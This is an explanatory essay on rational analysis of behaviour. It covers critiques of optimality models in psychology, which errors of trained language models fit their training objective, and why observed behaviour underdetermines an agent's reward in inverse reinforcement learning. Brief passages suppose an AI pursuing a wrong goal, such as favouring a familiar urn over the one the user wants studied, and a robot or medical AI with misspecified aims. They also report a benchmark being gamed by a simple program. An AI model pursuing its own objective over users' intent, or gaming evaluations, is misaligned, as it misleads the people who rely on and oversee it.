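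Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, object that modelers make or drop the rarity assumption to fit the data. In a related task, people read a rule such as "if A then 2", learn that there is an A, and judge whether a 2 follows. To fit 65 experiments on such inferences, the model has to assume that the properties are fairly common. Oaksford and Chater replied that people understand a rule differently when the experimenter asserts it than when they have to test it. That is possible, but the mathematics of information gain does not predict it.

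Rewording the rule provides another test. If the rule is "if there is an A, there is *not* a 2", people mostly turn the A and the 2, which is now the logical answer. The information account can explain this, because most numbers are not a 2 and so the property in the second half of the rule is common. But people could also just be choosing the cards the rule mentions, which would produce the same answers to both versions even if they weren't seeking information.

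People's choices also change when their objective does. In an experiment by Kris Kirby, people imagined checking for illegal drinking. The cards showed beer, ginger ale, an age of 22, and an age of 19, 12 or 4. The underage card corresponds to the 7 in Wason's task, and 86% of people turned it when the age was 19, compared with 71% when it was 4. The figure for the 4-year-old fell to 39% when the instructions warned that they could lose their job for checking an innocent person, and rose to 80% when they could lose it for missing a guilty one. Oaksford and Chater's model fits these results with a correlation of 0.94, but they chose the sizes of the rewards and penalties themselves. The direction of the changes is better evidence, since Kirby controlled the instructions.

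Donald Laming questioned the calculation itself, arguing that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. Oaksford and Chater disputed this in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996). Their later review, *Optimal data selection*, covers tests of the model's new predictions and experiments that seemed to contradict it, and concludes that some version of the model is still the best account of the task.

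### The cost of thinking

Anderson's third step assumes few computational limits, but thinking takes time and effort. *Resource-rational analysis*, which Lieder and Griffiths describe, includes those costs in the benchmark. The researcher lists the mental operations that people can perform and what each one costs, then looks for the strategy with the highest net value:

net value = expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

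People don't have to solve this problem every time they think. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution and learning have usually supplied a good strategy already, often a simple rule of thumb.

This can explain *anchoring*, in which people's estimates stay too close to their initial guess. Suppose someone's first guess is 40 units too low and each adjustment halves the error. They lose 1 point for each unit of error in their final estimate and 3 points for each adjustment. The third adjustment reduces the error from 10 to 5, saving 5 points, so it is worth making. The fourth would save only 2.5 points, so the best strategy is to stop after the third, with an estimate that is still 5 units too low and therefore biased toward the first guess.

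Another example is *probability matching*. If one option is right 90% of the time and the other is right the remaining 10%, people tend to choose the first about 90% of the time. This makes them right 82% of the time, when always choosing the first would make them right 90% of the time. Edward Vul and colleagues showed that people would behave this way if they imagined a single outcome, based on their experience, and acted on it. If acting takes three seconds and imagining an outcome takes one, imagining one outcome gives about 12 correct choices a minute. Imagining three and going with the majority gives about 9, and guessing gives 10. If acting takes a minute, imagining three outcomes gives a higher rate of correct choices than imagining one.

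Consistent with this, people move toward always choosing the better option as the money at stake grows. The explanation is less convincing when people face the same choice repeatedly, because someone who remembered which option usually pays could choose it without imagining anything.

Adding a penalty for effort to the benchmark makes it harder to separate ability from preference. In the anchoring example, the person stops after three adjustments because the penalty for each one is three times the penalty for a unit of error. Someone who finds adjustments twice as hard should stop at the same point as someone who cares half as much about accuracy. Paying people more for accuracy can show that they were able to do better, but if they don't improve, the payment may have been too small.

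### Can an analyst rationalize anything?

An analyst who can choose the goal, the environment and the costs after seeing the data can make almost any behavior look optimal. Bowers and Davis call such explanations "just-so stories". In one of their examples, soccer goalkeepers save more penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they usually jump before the kick. Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues argued that jumping early is still optimal, because goalkeepers feel worse about conceding a goal if they haven't jumped, and they want to avoid that feeling too. This is plausible, but if goalkeepers had waited, the analyst could have called that optimal too, by treating saving penalties as their only objective.

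Beliefs about the environment can be equally flexible. Yair Weiss and colleagues explained why moving objects look slower at low contrast by proposing that people expect most things to move slowly, but they had no direct evidence for this expectation. Other researchers then found that fast objects can look faster at low contrast, and two proponents of a similar model wrote that a different expectation about high speeds would let it fit such results.

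In a related criticism of what they called "Bayesian Fundamentalism", the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love complained that researchers seldom compare models with different assumptions about the same behavior. *Post hoc rationalism in science* (2011), a commentary on their article, extended the criticism to any approach that declares judgments rational after the data have been collected. Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that nobody holds the position Jones and Love attack and that researchers do compare models.

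Griffiths and colleagues argue that optimality is a tool for generating explanations, and that each model is a hypothesis about which problem people are solving. A particular model can be wrong even if the general approach cannot, and they think the same is true of other approaches to the mind. Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that in practice researchers treat a model's success as evidence that people are near-optimal.

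### What constrains the choice

Griffiths and colleagues say that researchers should test a model by making new predictions. The goalkeeper explanation, for instance, implies that goalkeepers would wait more often if they had an excuse for standing still, such as a coach's order, because conceding a goal would then no longer look like a lack of effort.

Lieder and Griffiths describe a successful prediction about people choosing among bets. Each bet's payoffs were hidden until the person clicked on them. A computer searched for the best strategy given the cost of looking, and found one that researchers had not described before. When the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the others, a person using this strategy looks only at the payoffs for that outcome and takes the first bet that is good enough. In a later experiment, people used the strategy in just those conditions.

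Researchers can also measure the environment separately. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), most rational analyses lack hard evidence about the environments they assume and explain results already known. Memory is a partial exception. Anderson and Lael Schooler counted how often words reappeared in *New York Times* headlines, as a stand-in for how often readers need to recall what the words refer to. The pattern resembled the one the memory model had assumed. Later work with large collections of Twitter and Reddit messages led researchers to change the model, so the measurements constrained it.

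Lieder and Griffiths also recommend independent measurements of people's limits and of the resources that thinking uses, like the measurements of the eye that Geisler used. In a study that OECS describes, researchers measured how precisely people moved in simple tasks. They then predicted differences in how those people would play a fast video game by assuming that each person made the best choices their precision allowed. When it is unclear which strategy people use, Howes, Lewis and Vera (2009) propose calculating how much people would earn with each one instead of picking whichever fits the data.

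Once the costs are specified, people can fail the test. In one planning study that Lieder and Griffiths report, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, and their planning steps matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. In some perceptual tasks that pay for correct answers, people spend too long gathering evidence. An analyst could again explain this by a wish to be right, but would need separate evidence of that wish.

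Even when researchers have measured the environment, more than one explanation may fit people's behavior. Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict quantities such as the life span of a man who is now 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96. They used a Bayesian model to calculate the best answers from real statistics, and people's predictions often matched those answers. Michael Mozer and colleagues then showed that a simple rule using two remembered examples fitted the data equally well. New experiments favored the Bayesian model over that rule, but Bowers and Davis suggest an even simpler explanation for the life-span predictions. People may know that life expectancy is about 75, and add a few years if the man is already older.

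## Which language-model errors are optimal for the objective the model was trained on?

Researchers who apply rational analysis to people have to guess what problem the mind is solving, but they know more about a neural network because engineers wrote its training objective. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend starting from that objective to explain what a model does. Most language models first learn to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in text from the internet. The model's penalty is larger when it assigned a lower probability to the token that came next. A perfect predictor of that text would still give some answers that users consider wrong, and a model that gives the same answers has not failed at its training objective.

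The optimal predictor depends on the situations in which it has to do well. Two predictors that are optimal for different situations can disagree, so researchers compare a network with each of them.

### Two urns

Suppose a network trains on balls from two urns, one with 90% red balls and 10% blue, the other with 10% red and 90% blue. In each round, the trainer picks an urn at random and draws balls from it, putting each one back, while the network predicts the next color. After training, the network sees a sample of 6 red balls and 4 blue ones. How likely is the next ball to be red?

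A solver that considers only the two training urns first works out which one it is probably facing. Each red ball favors the first urn by 9 to 1, and each blue ball favors the second by 9 to 1. Four of the red balls cancel out the four blue ones, and the other two leave odds of 81 to 1 for the first urn:

P(red) = (81/82) × 0.9 + (1/82) × 0.1 = 0.89

A solver with a uniform prior starts out considering every proportion of red balls equally likely. Its best answer comes from adding one imaginary ball of each color to the sample:

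P(red) = (6 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.58

Each answer is optimal for one target and wrong for the other. The table gives the average penalty, in bits, for the next prediction, using the standard −log₂ of the probability given to the color that appears.

| Answer | If the sample came from a training urn | If it came from a new urn, with all proportions equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.43 |
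| 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

A single answer of 0.89 proves little, since a network could also arrive at it by miscounting. Other samples help to rule that out:

| Sample | Best answer for the two training urns | Best answer with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 red, 5 blue | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 red, 1 blue | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 6 red, 4 blue | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 60 red, 40 blue | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The solvers give the same answer for an even split and nearly the same answer for 9 red and 1 blue, a typical training sample. The largest sample best distinguishes a learned prior from poor skill. With more evidence, a solver that is only imprecise should get closer to 0.60, while one that considers only the training urns becomes more confident in 0.90.

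### Memorizing and generalizing predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, made this comparison with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They studied *in-context learning*, in which a network adapts its predictions to the examples in its input without any change to its weights. An optimal predictor does this by averaging over the tasks it might be facing:

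prediction = Σ P(task | examples so far) × prediction for that task

The *memorizing predictor* averages over only the tasks in the training set, and it predicts 0.89 in the two-urn example. The *generalizing predictor* averages over the whole distribution that the researchers drew those tasks from, and it predicts 0.58 in the same example.

Wurgaft and colleagues used three settings:

- **Balls and urns:** The network predicts the next ball from an urn, as in the example above but with more types of ball and usually many more urns.
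- **Linear regression:** The network sees inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule with some noise, then predicts the output for a new input. The memorizing predictor considers only the rules used in training.
- **Classification:** The network sees noisy items with labels of 0 or 1, then has to label one of those items when it appears again. It can recall the label from training or find the matching item earlier in the sequence.

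To place a network between the two predictors, they measured how far its outputs were from each:

r = [distance to generalizing − distance to memorizing] / distance between the two predictors

relative distance = (r + 1) / 2

The result is 0 for a network that matches the generalizing predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorizing predictor. If we use the plain difference between probabilities as the distance, a network that answers 0.80 to the urn question scores 0.71. But a network that is certain of red also scores 1, even though it matches neither predictor, so the researchers reported the absolute distances as well.

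The networks behaved like the memorizing predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalizing one when trained on many. With an intermediate number of tasks, they first came close to the generalizing predictor, then moved toward the memorizing one as training continued, losing much of their ability to handle new tasks.

The generalizing answer is usually the error when judged by the training objective. A network that answers 0.58 in the urn example has a loss 0.33 bits higher than necessary on its training urns. Some earlier researchers called such behavior non-Bayesian for this reason. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that we should ask under which assumptions it is Bayesian, since it is optimal for the wider range of tasks.

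### Loss against complexity

Why would training produce a strategy that does worse on the training objective? Wurgaft and colleagues explain this with a second layer of Bayesian inference, in which training gradually shifts belief from one predictor to the other. They assume that networks favor simple solutions and that additional training data have diminishing effects. The log odds in favor of the memorizing predictor are then

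η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training. ΔL is the *loss gap*, or how much lower the memorizing predictor's average penalty is on training data. ΔK is the *complexity gap*:

ΔK = log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The researchers estimated each one by compressing the predictor's code and data as far as they could. The memorizing predictor has to store every training task, so K_M grows with the number of tasks.

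Early in training, N is small and complexity decides the matter, so the network generalizes. As N grows, the loss gap eventually outweighs the complexity gap and the network memorizes. Setting η to zero gives the amount of training at which the switch happens:

N* = [ΔK / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of the complexity gap to the loss gap would quadruple the training needed. When there are so many tasks that both predictors give nearly the same answers, the loss gap almost disappears and the network may never switch.

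For each setting, the researchers fitted only α, β and γ, using 11 training runs. They predicted the networks' outputs by averaging the two predictors with weights calculated from η. On average, R² was 0.97 in linear regression, rank correlation was 0.97 for balls and urns, and agreement was 0.92 in classification. The theory also correctly predicted that the time before the switch would grow faster than the number of tasks, although the last two measured switches deviated from the predicted curve. Wider networks memorized more, as if their penalty for complexity were smaller.

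This evidence is stronger than that in many rational analyses of people. Bowers and Davis complained that modelers choose priors to fit the data, but here both priors come from tasks the researchers generated. The main weakness is that they tested only two predictors, and a close match to one does not rule out a third that nobody tried. Some of the same researchers had earlier found four strategies in a related task. The theory also covers only sequences from the training tasks, so it does not yet predict how a network will mix the two strategies on a new urn.

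### From small networks to language models

Nobody can list all the tasks in a language model's training text, so researchers can't construct its memorizing predictor. But they can test the model on sequences where they know the best prediction. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the curve. When the researchers moved the curve's average from 300 to 700 partway through, the model's predicted average soon shifted too, but its predictions stayed too spread out for about 300 more tokens.

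*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compares models with a Bayesian reasoner that watches flips of a biased coin. It attributes most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating. *BayesBench* (2026) compares models with a solver with a uniform prior over 100 flips. Smaller models' predictions often stay too close to 50%, while larger models' predictions often move too far toward 0% or 100%.

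An unusual prior could explain overconfidence after a few flips. But after 100 flips of a fair coin, a predictor whose prior gave fair coins a reasonable chance should be back near 50%. Overconfidence that lasts that long must come from faulty updating or from a prior that excludes fair coins, like the memorizing predictor's prior in the urn example.

### Answers that are too probable

An earlier line of work looked for traces of next-token prediction in tasks where probability should not matter. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, took their approach partly from Anderson's rational analysis. When a model decodes a secret message, they argued, it faces the problem of finding the output that maximizes

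P(input | output) × P(output)

In a *shift cipher*, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, only one message fits the input, so P(output) should make no difference. But a model that decodes imperfectly will treat several messages as possible, and how common each one is will influence its choice. If its decoding favors the true message by 20 to 1 but a wrong message is 100 times as common, the wrong message comes out 5 times as likely.

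GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a natural sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It reversed word lists correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not. Ku and colleagues report that it counted letters correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. Its mistakes also tended toward familiar text, as when it changed the unusual name "Annathon" in one message to "Annabeth".

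The model makes these errors because it decodes the cipher imperfectly. Its wrong answers are common phrases because the training objective gave it a prior that favors them. If it decoded the cipher perfectly, the prior would not affect its answers. An ideal observer that read the cipher equally unreliably would make many of the same errors.

McCoy and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, which has more to do with skill alone. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. Nothing obvious makes 457.6 the more probable text, so this looks like poor arithmetic from lack of practice. The researchers claimed only that rare tasks are harder for language models. They mostly used simple prompts, so the scores don't measure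 what GPT-4 could do at its best.

*Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) finds that the logical structure of a problem, in addition to probability, helps predict whether a model will solve it.

Later models do better on these tasks but still show the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, which OpenAI had also trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared but partly returned when the researchers made the tasks harder.

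In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) removed decoding skill from the test. They gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random letters and asked which of the 26 possible shifts had produced them. Random letters contain no evidence for any shift, but each model consistently favored some shifts. A model that decodes reliably would rarely need this kind of prior preference to decode a real message.

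*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) finds a similar contrast in probability problems. Models do well on standard exercises and worse on counterintuitive ones that need no harder mathematics, which suggests that they sometimes rely on familiar wording. Models that reason explicitly generally do better.

### Falsehoods learned by imitation

A larger model trained on the same text should make an error less often if the error comes from poor prediction, and more often if a good predictor would produce it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) used this contrast to study false answers. When asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643, which is a failure to learn from its training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only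 that you smash a mirror. The paper calls the superstition an *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that is likely in the training text.

*TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods* tests models on 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of common misconceptions. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best model was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person.

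Part of this trend could come from the scoring, because an empty answer such as "No comment" counts as truthful and larger models gave more informative answers. However, larger models also did worse when choosing among fixed answers. To test whether the questions were confusing, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these questions. Rewording the original questions made little difference. These results are good evidence that the models were repeating misconceptions, although the researchers could not rule out subtler weaknesses related to the meaning of the questions.

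An imitative falsehood isn't always optimal, even for imitation. If 60% of texts give the myth and 40% give the truth, a perfect predictor assigns the myth a probability of 60%. Lin and colleagues had each model produce the most likely text at every step, so a model that assigns the myth a probability of 60% can give the false answer every time.

The trend with size has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now often score highest. Scores also seem to rise with size in recent *base models*, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to be helpful or truthful. The post introduces a version with two answers per question because *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple program could score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Models scored similarly on both versions, so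 they probably weren't relying on the program's method.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, truthfulness fell as reasoning improved among models below a certain size, and rose with reasoning among larger ones. The turning point ranged from 120 million to 7 billion parameters. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-3, whose 175-billion-parameter version was less truthful than smaller ones. One reason may be that Lin and colleagues tested many of their questions on that version and discarded those it consistently answered correctly.

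Some model families trained on carefully selected data showed no fall. Amin could not fully separate the effect of data selection from that of other changes in training, but the result makes sense if the models are imitating, because a perfect predictor of text with fewer myths would repeat fewer of them. Selecting the data changes which answer is optimal, even though the training objective is still to predict the next token.

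*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that larger models begin long answers more accurately but deteriorate more as they continue. On one benchmark, about 63% of the claims at the start of an answer were unsupported for the smallest Qwen3 model and 11% for the largest. By the end, these rates had risen by about 14% and 153% of their starting values, which works out to about 72% and 28%, so the largest model was still much more reliable.

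These errors do not look like successful imitation. Chakrabarti compared models with a stronger one and found that their predictions diverged sharply where the false claims began. Steering each model away from words where this divergence was unusually large removed 35–74% of the false claims. If the false claims were the best predictions of the text, a better predictor should have made the same predictions more often.

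### From a predictor to a goal

A network that matches the memorizing predictor behaves as if only the training urns existed. That describes a learned prior or a strategy. The rival predictor has the same objective of predicting the next ball, so the network's error on a new urn is more like a false belief than a wrong goal. Even the prior is only a description of behavior. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models calculate a prior, and Cheng and colleagues say that the prior they describe summarizes a model's preferences and may not exist inside it.

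A different objective could produce the same answers. A solver that considers every proportion of red balls possible but loses points only for errors on the two training urns would also answer 0.89, and it would match the memorizing predictor on every other sample.

A network that only predicts balls also has no way to pursue a goal. To test for one, we could let the network choose which urn to predict and tell it that the user wants to learn about an urn with unknown contents. A network that aims to keep its own prediction errors low would choose the familiar urn with 90% red balls, while one that only has the memorizing predictor's prior would have no reason to avoid the unknown urn.

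TruthfulQA provides somewhat better evidence about objectives, because researchers have changed what models aim for while holding ability roughly fixed. Prompts that encouraged truthful answers raised GPT-3's score, so at least some of its false answers were not due to a lack of ability. The benchmark's creators also report that base models score well below chat models that perform similarly on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. They attribute much of the difference to later training that makes models more inclined to tell the truth. But developers may have used TruthfulQA or similar questions in that training, so some chat models may have learned the answers.

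## Why can the same errors fit many different objectives?

The urn network's predictions fit both a narrow prior and a different objective. The same ambiguity arises with any system we know only by its behavior.

A robot moves along a corridor of three squares, with its charger at the left end. Its designers want it to stay near the charger, so they score it 2 points for each step it spends at the left end, 1 in the middle and 0 at the right end. At every step, the robot tries to move left or right. Wherever the designers put it down, it walks to the right end and stays there, pushing against the wall, which earns it the lowest possible score from that starting square.

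At least four accounts fit what the robot does:

- **Wrong goal:** The robot is heading for the right end and knows how to get there.
- **False belief:** It is heading for the charger but has the charger's location wrong.
- **Reversed planner:** It has the intended objective and knows where the charger is, but its planner picks the actions that earn the least. A misplaced minus sign in the code could cause this.
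- **Indifferent planner:** Its planner returns "go right" whatever the objective is.

The designers could try to tell these apart by changing the corridor:

| Test | Wrong goal | False belief | Reversed planner | Indifferent planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the corridor as it is | Goes right | Goes right | Goes right | Goes right |
| Show the robot where the charger is | Goes right | Goes left | Goes right | Goes right |
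| Move the charger to the right end | Goes right | Goes right | Goes left | Goes right |
| Close off the right end with a door that a lever opens | Pulls the lever | Pulls the lever | Pulls the lever | Pushes against the door |

The tests can distinguish these accounts as described, but each account has variants that the tests don't rule out. The robot may be so sure of the charger's location that it disregards its camera. A planner that ignores rewards can still pull levers if its fixed rule is to go right and open any door in the way. A reversed planner will keep going right after the charger moves if the points are for being at the left end, whether or not a charger is there.

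### Any reward fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that such variants never run out. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which together produce its policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner includes all of the agent's biases and irrationality, so it also includes any false beliefs. The observer knows the policy perfectly and can predict every action, so the only remaining task is to divide the policy into a planner and a reward.

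Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward is. In the corridor, this is the indifferent planner. Walking right is therefore compatible with wanting the charger, wanting to avoid it, or wanting something unrelated to the corridor.

This matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever a helper does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible. If the robot's planner were reversed, someone who carried it to the right end because it always goes there would do it the most harm.

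Three of the possible divisions are *degenerate*, meaning that they fit any policy at all and explain nothing:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed policy for every reward | 0 for everything | The agent never makes one |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the agent takes in each state, 0 for any other | The agent never makes one |
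| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the agent takes in each state, 0 for any other | Every action is one |

With the greedy planner, the robot earns a point for each attempt to move right, including those that end at the wall.

### Why simplicity does not help

The usual answer to results like this is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. They show that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

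1. Take any planner and reward that fit the policy. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short extra instruction to become a program for the policy. The policy is therefore never much more complex than a pair that fits it.
2. A few short instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the greedy one, they are "give 1 point for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, then take the action with the most points".
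3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits.

A similar argument shows that simplicity cannot reliably distinguish a reward from its negative. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and barely lengthens the program. In the corridor, the intended rewards are 2, 1 and 0 from left to right. Their negatives are −2, −1 and 0, and adding 2 to each gives 0, 1 and 2, which are sensible rewards for a robot whose goal is to be at the right end. The wrong-goal and reversed-planner explanations therefore differ only in the signs of the planner and the reward.

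"Slightly longer" depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair takes a single character to write and every other pair is very long. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, being 10 bits shorter makes an explanation about 1,000 times as likely. But a different language could make the rival explanation 10 bits shorter instead, so the difference in length would be weak evidence about the agent.

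They also conjecture that the sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One experiment found that the last digits of people's Social Security numbers, though irrelevant, changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to specify how strong this bias is for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

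The conjecture is less plausible for an engineered robot. A short reward function and a standard search procedure may be the most compact way to describe how the robot behaves in many different buildings. The shortest program for its policy would then contain both, and in the degenerate account that whole program would be the planner. Simplicity would then not count against the sensible account, but would favor it slightly at most.

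### The ordinary ambiguity of rewards

Researchers had known of a milder ambiguity since 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behavior. In the basic version, the observer knows how the environment works and assumes that the agent's policy is optimal. That assumption rules out the false belief and both faulty planners, so only the reward is uncertain.

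Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's test for whether a reward fits. For every action a, it must satisfy

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of reaching each square under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix, and the discount γ is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each square, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. The inequality therefore requires the policy's move to lead somewhere at least as valuable as any other move.

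With a discount of 0.9, the test for the corridor comes down to two conditions:

middle ≤ right

left ≤ 0.9 × right + 0.1 × middle

Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 from left to right meet both conditions. So do rewards of 1.8, 1 and 2, which would make the charger's end almost as rewarding as the other end. Rewards of 0 everywhere also meet them, because no action would then be a mistake.

Amin and Singh distinguish two sources of this ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity comes from the units. Adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change how an optimal agent acts in any environment, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but it is harmless. They treat a reward function that is 0 everywhere the same way, since no experiment can rule it out.

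*Experimental* ambiguity arises because a single environment doesn't test enough of the agent's preferences. Amin and Singh prove that a researcher who can freely choose where each action leads can eliminate this ambiguity with a small number of environments. In the corridor, for instance, the designers could offer the robot a gamble. From the middle, moving left would take it to the left end, while moving right would take it to the right end with probability q and otherwise leave it in the middle. The robot would then stay where it landed. A robot with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 always takes the gamble, while one with rewards of 1.8, 1 and 2 goes left whenever q is below 0.8. The designers can find the value of q at which the robot switches to within a thousandth by using ten such corridors, each halving the range of possible values.

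New environments rule out rival rewards in this way only if the agent is optimal in all of them. An agent that had the opposite rewards and minimized them would make the same choice as the optimal agent in every gamble, so the designers would measure its preferences precisely but get them backward. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann treat irrationality as a separate and worse source of ambiguity.

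### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Since no real agent is perfectly optimal, researchers often assume that it is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that it makes mistakes at random but makes costly ones less often:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of action)

A higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 1 and going right is worth 1 point more than going left, the agent goes right 73% of the time.

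Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong an observer's model of the planner can be before the observer infers the wrong reward. If the observer assumes the agent is optimal, any departure from optimality removes the guarantee of inferring the right reward. The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error, and still yields a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes its best actions more often than the others, whatever the exact frequencies.

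An observer using the Boltzmann model can therefore infer the objective of a robot that often makes random errors, but not of one that takes the worse action every time because it has a false belief about the charger. The observer would conclude that this robot prefers the right end, and more data would make the observer more confident in that conclusion.

The observer also has to assume a discount and a model of how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and Abate found in 2023 that an error in either can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that an error in either, however small, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the real one, although in 2023 they had expected a small error to do little damage.

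For example, suppose the real discount in the corridor is 0.91 and the observer assumes 0.90. The observer could add to the inferred rewards a bonus of 900 points whenever the robot arrives at or remains on the right-end square, and a penalty of 1,000 points for each step that starts there. The penalty comes one step after the bonus, so a discount of 0.90 reduces it to 900 points. The two then cancel, and the robot's behavior gives the observer no reason to reject them. The real discount reduces the penalty only to 910 points, so each visit lowers the total by 10 points, far more than the 1 or 2 points in the robot's actual objective.

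This is a worst case, and an observer who preferred small, simple rewards would never add those amounts. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the candidate rewards may avoid some of the problem, if the candidates still include the true reward. Errors in β are harmless, since they don't affect how the inferred reward ranks policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a longer treatment, cites experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the planner led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors. These results are more encouraging than the theorems, which concern what an observer can guarantee.

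### Predicting behavior without knowing the goal

For some purposes, knowing what a system will do next is enough, even if its objective stays unclear. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much past behavior reveals about a system's choices in a new environment. They assume that the system picks whatever it expects to work best, which excludes reversed and indifferent planners. They also assume at first that the observer knows the system's objective and that the system is *grounded*, meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the training environment. The observer still doesn't know what the system believes about the new environment.

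In the main example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments using their exact success rates at each level of blood pressure. Doctors then consider using it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. In the training data, blood pressure was correlated with unrecorded traits, so either blood pressure itself or those traits could affect how well a treatment works. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs the AI could have that agree on all the training data but favor different treatments for the new patients.

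They then calculate the range of possible *preference gaps*. The gap is how much better the AI expects treatment 1 to do than treatment 0, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| What the observer assumes about the AI | Possible preference gap |
|---|---|
| Its beliefs about the training environment are exactly right | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| It has its own measure of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when the intended measure shows a healthy patient | −0.64 to 0.82 |
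| It has its own measure of health, with no known relation to the intended one | −1 to 1 |

All four ranges include 0, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The last two rows allow for a wrong goal. A goal that closely tracks the intended one widens the range only a little, while an unrelated goal makes the training data useless for prediction. The data are also useless if the AI is told that something about blood pressure will change but not how.

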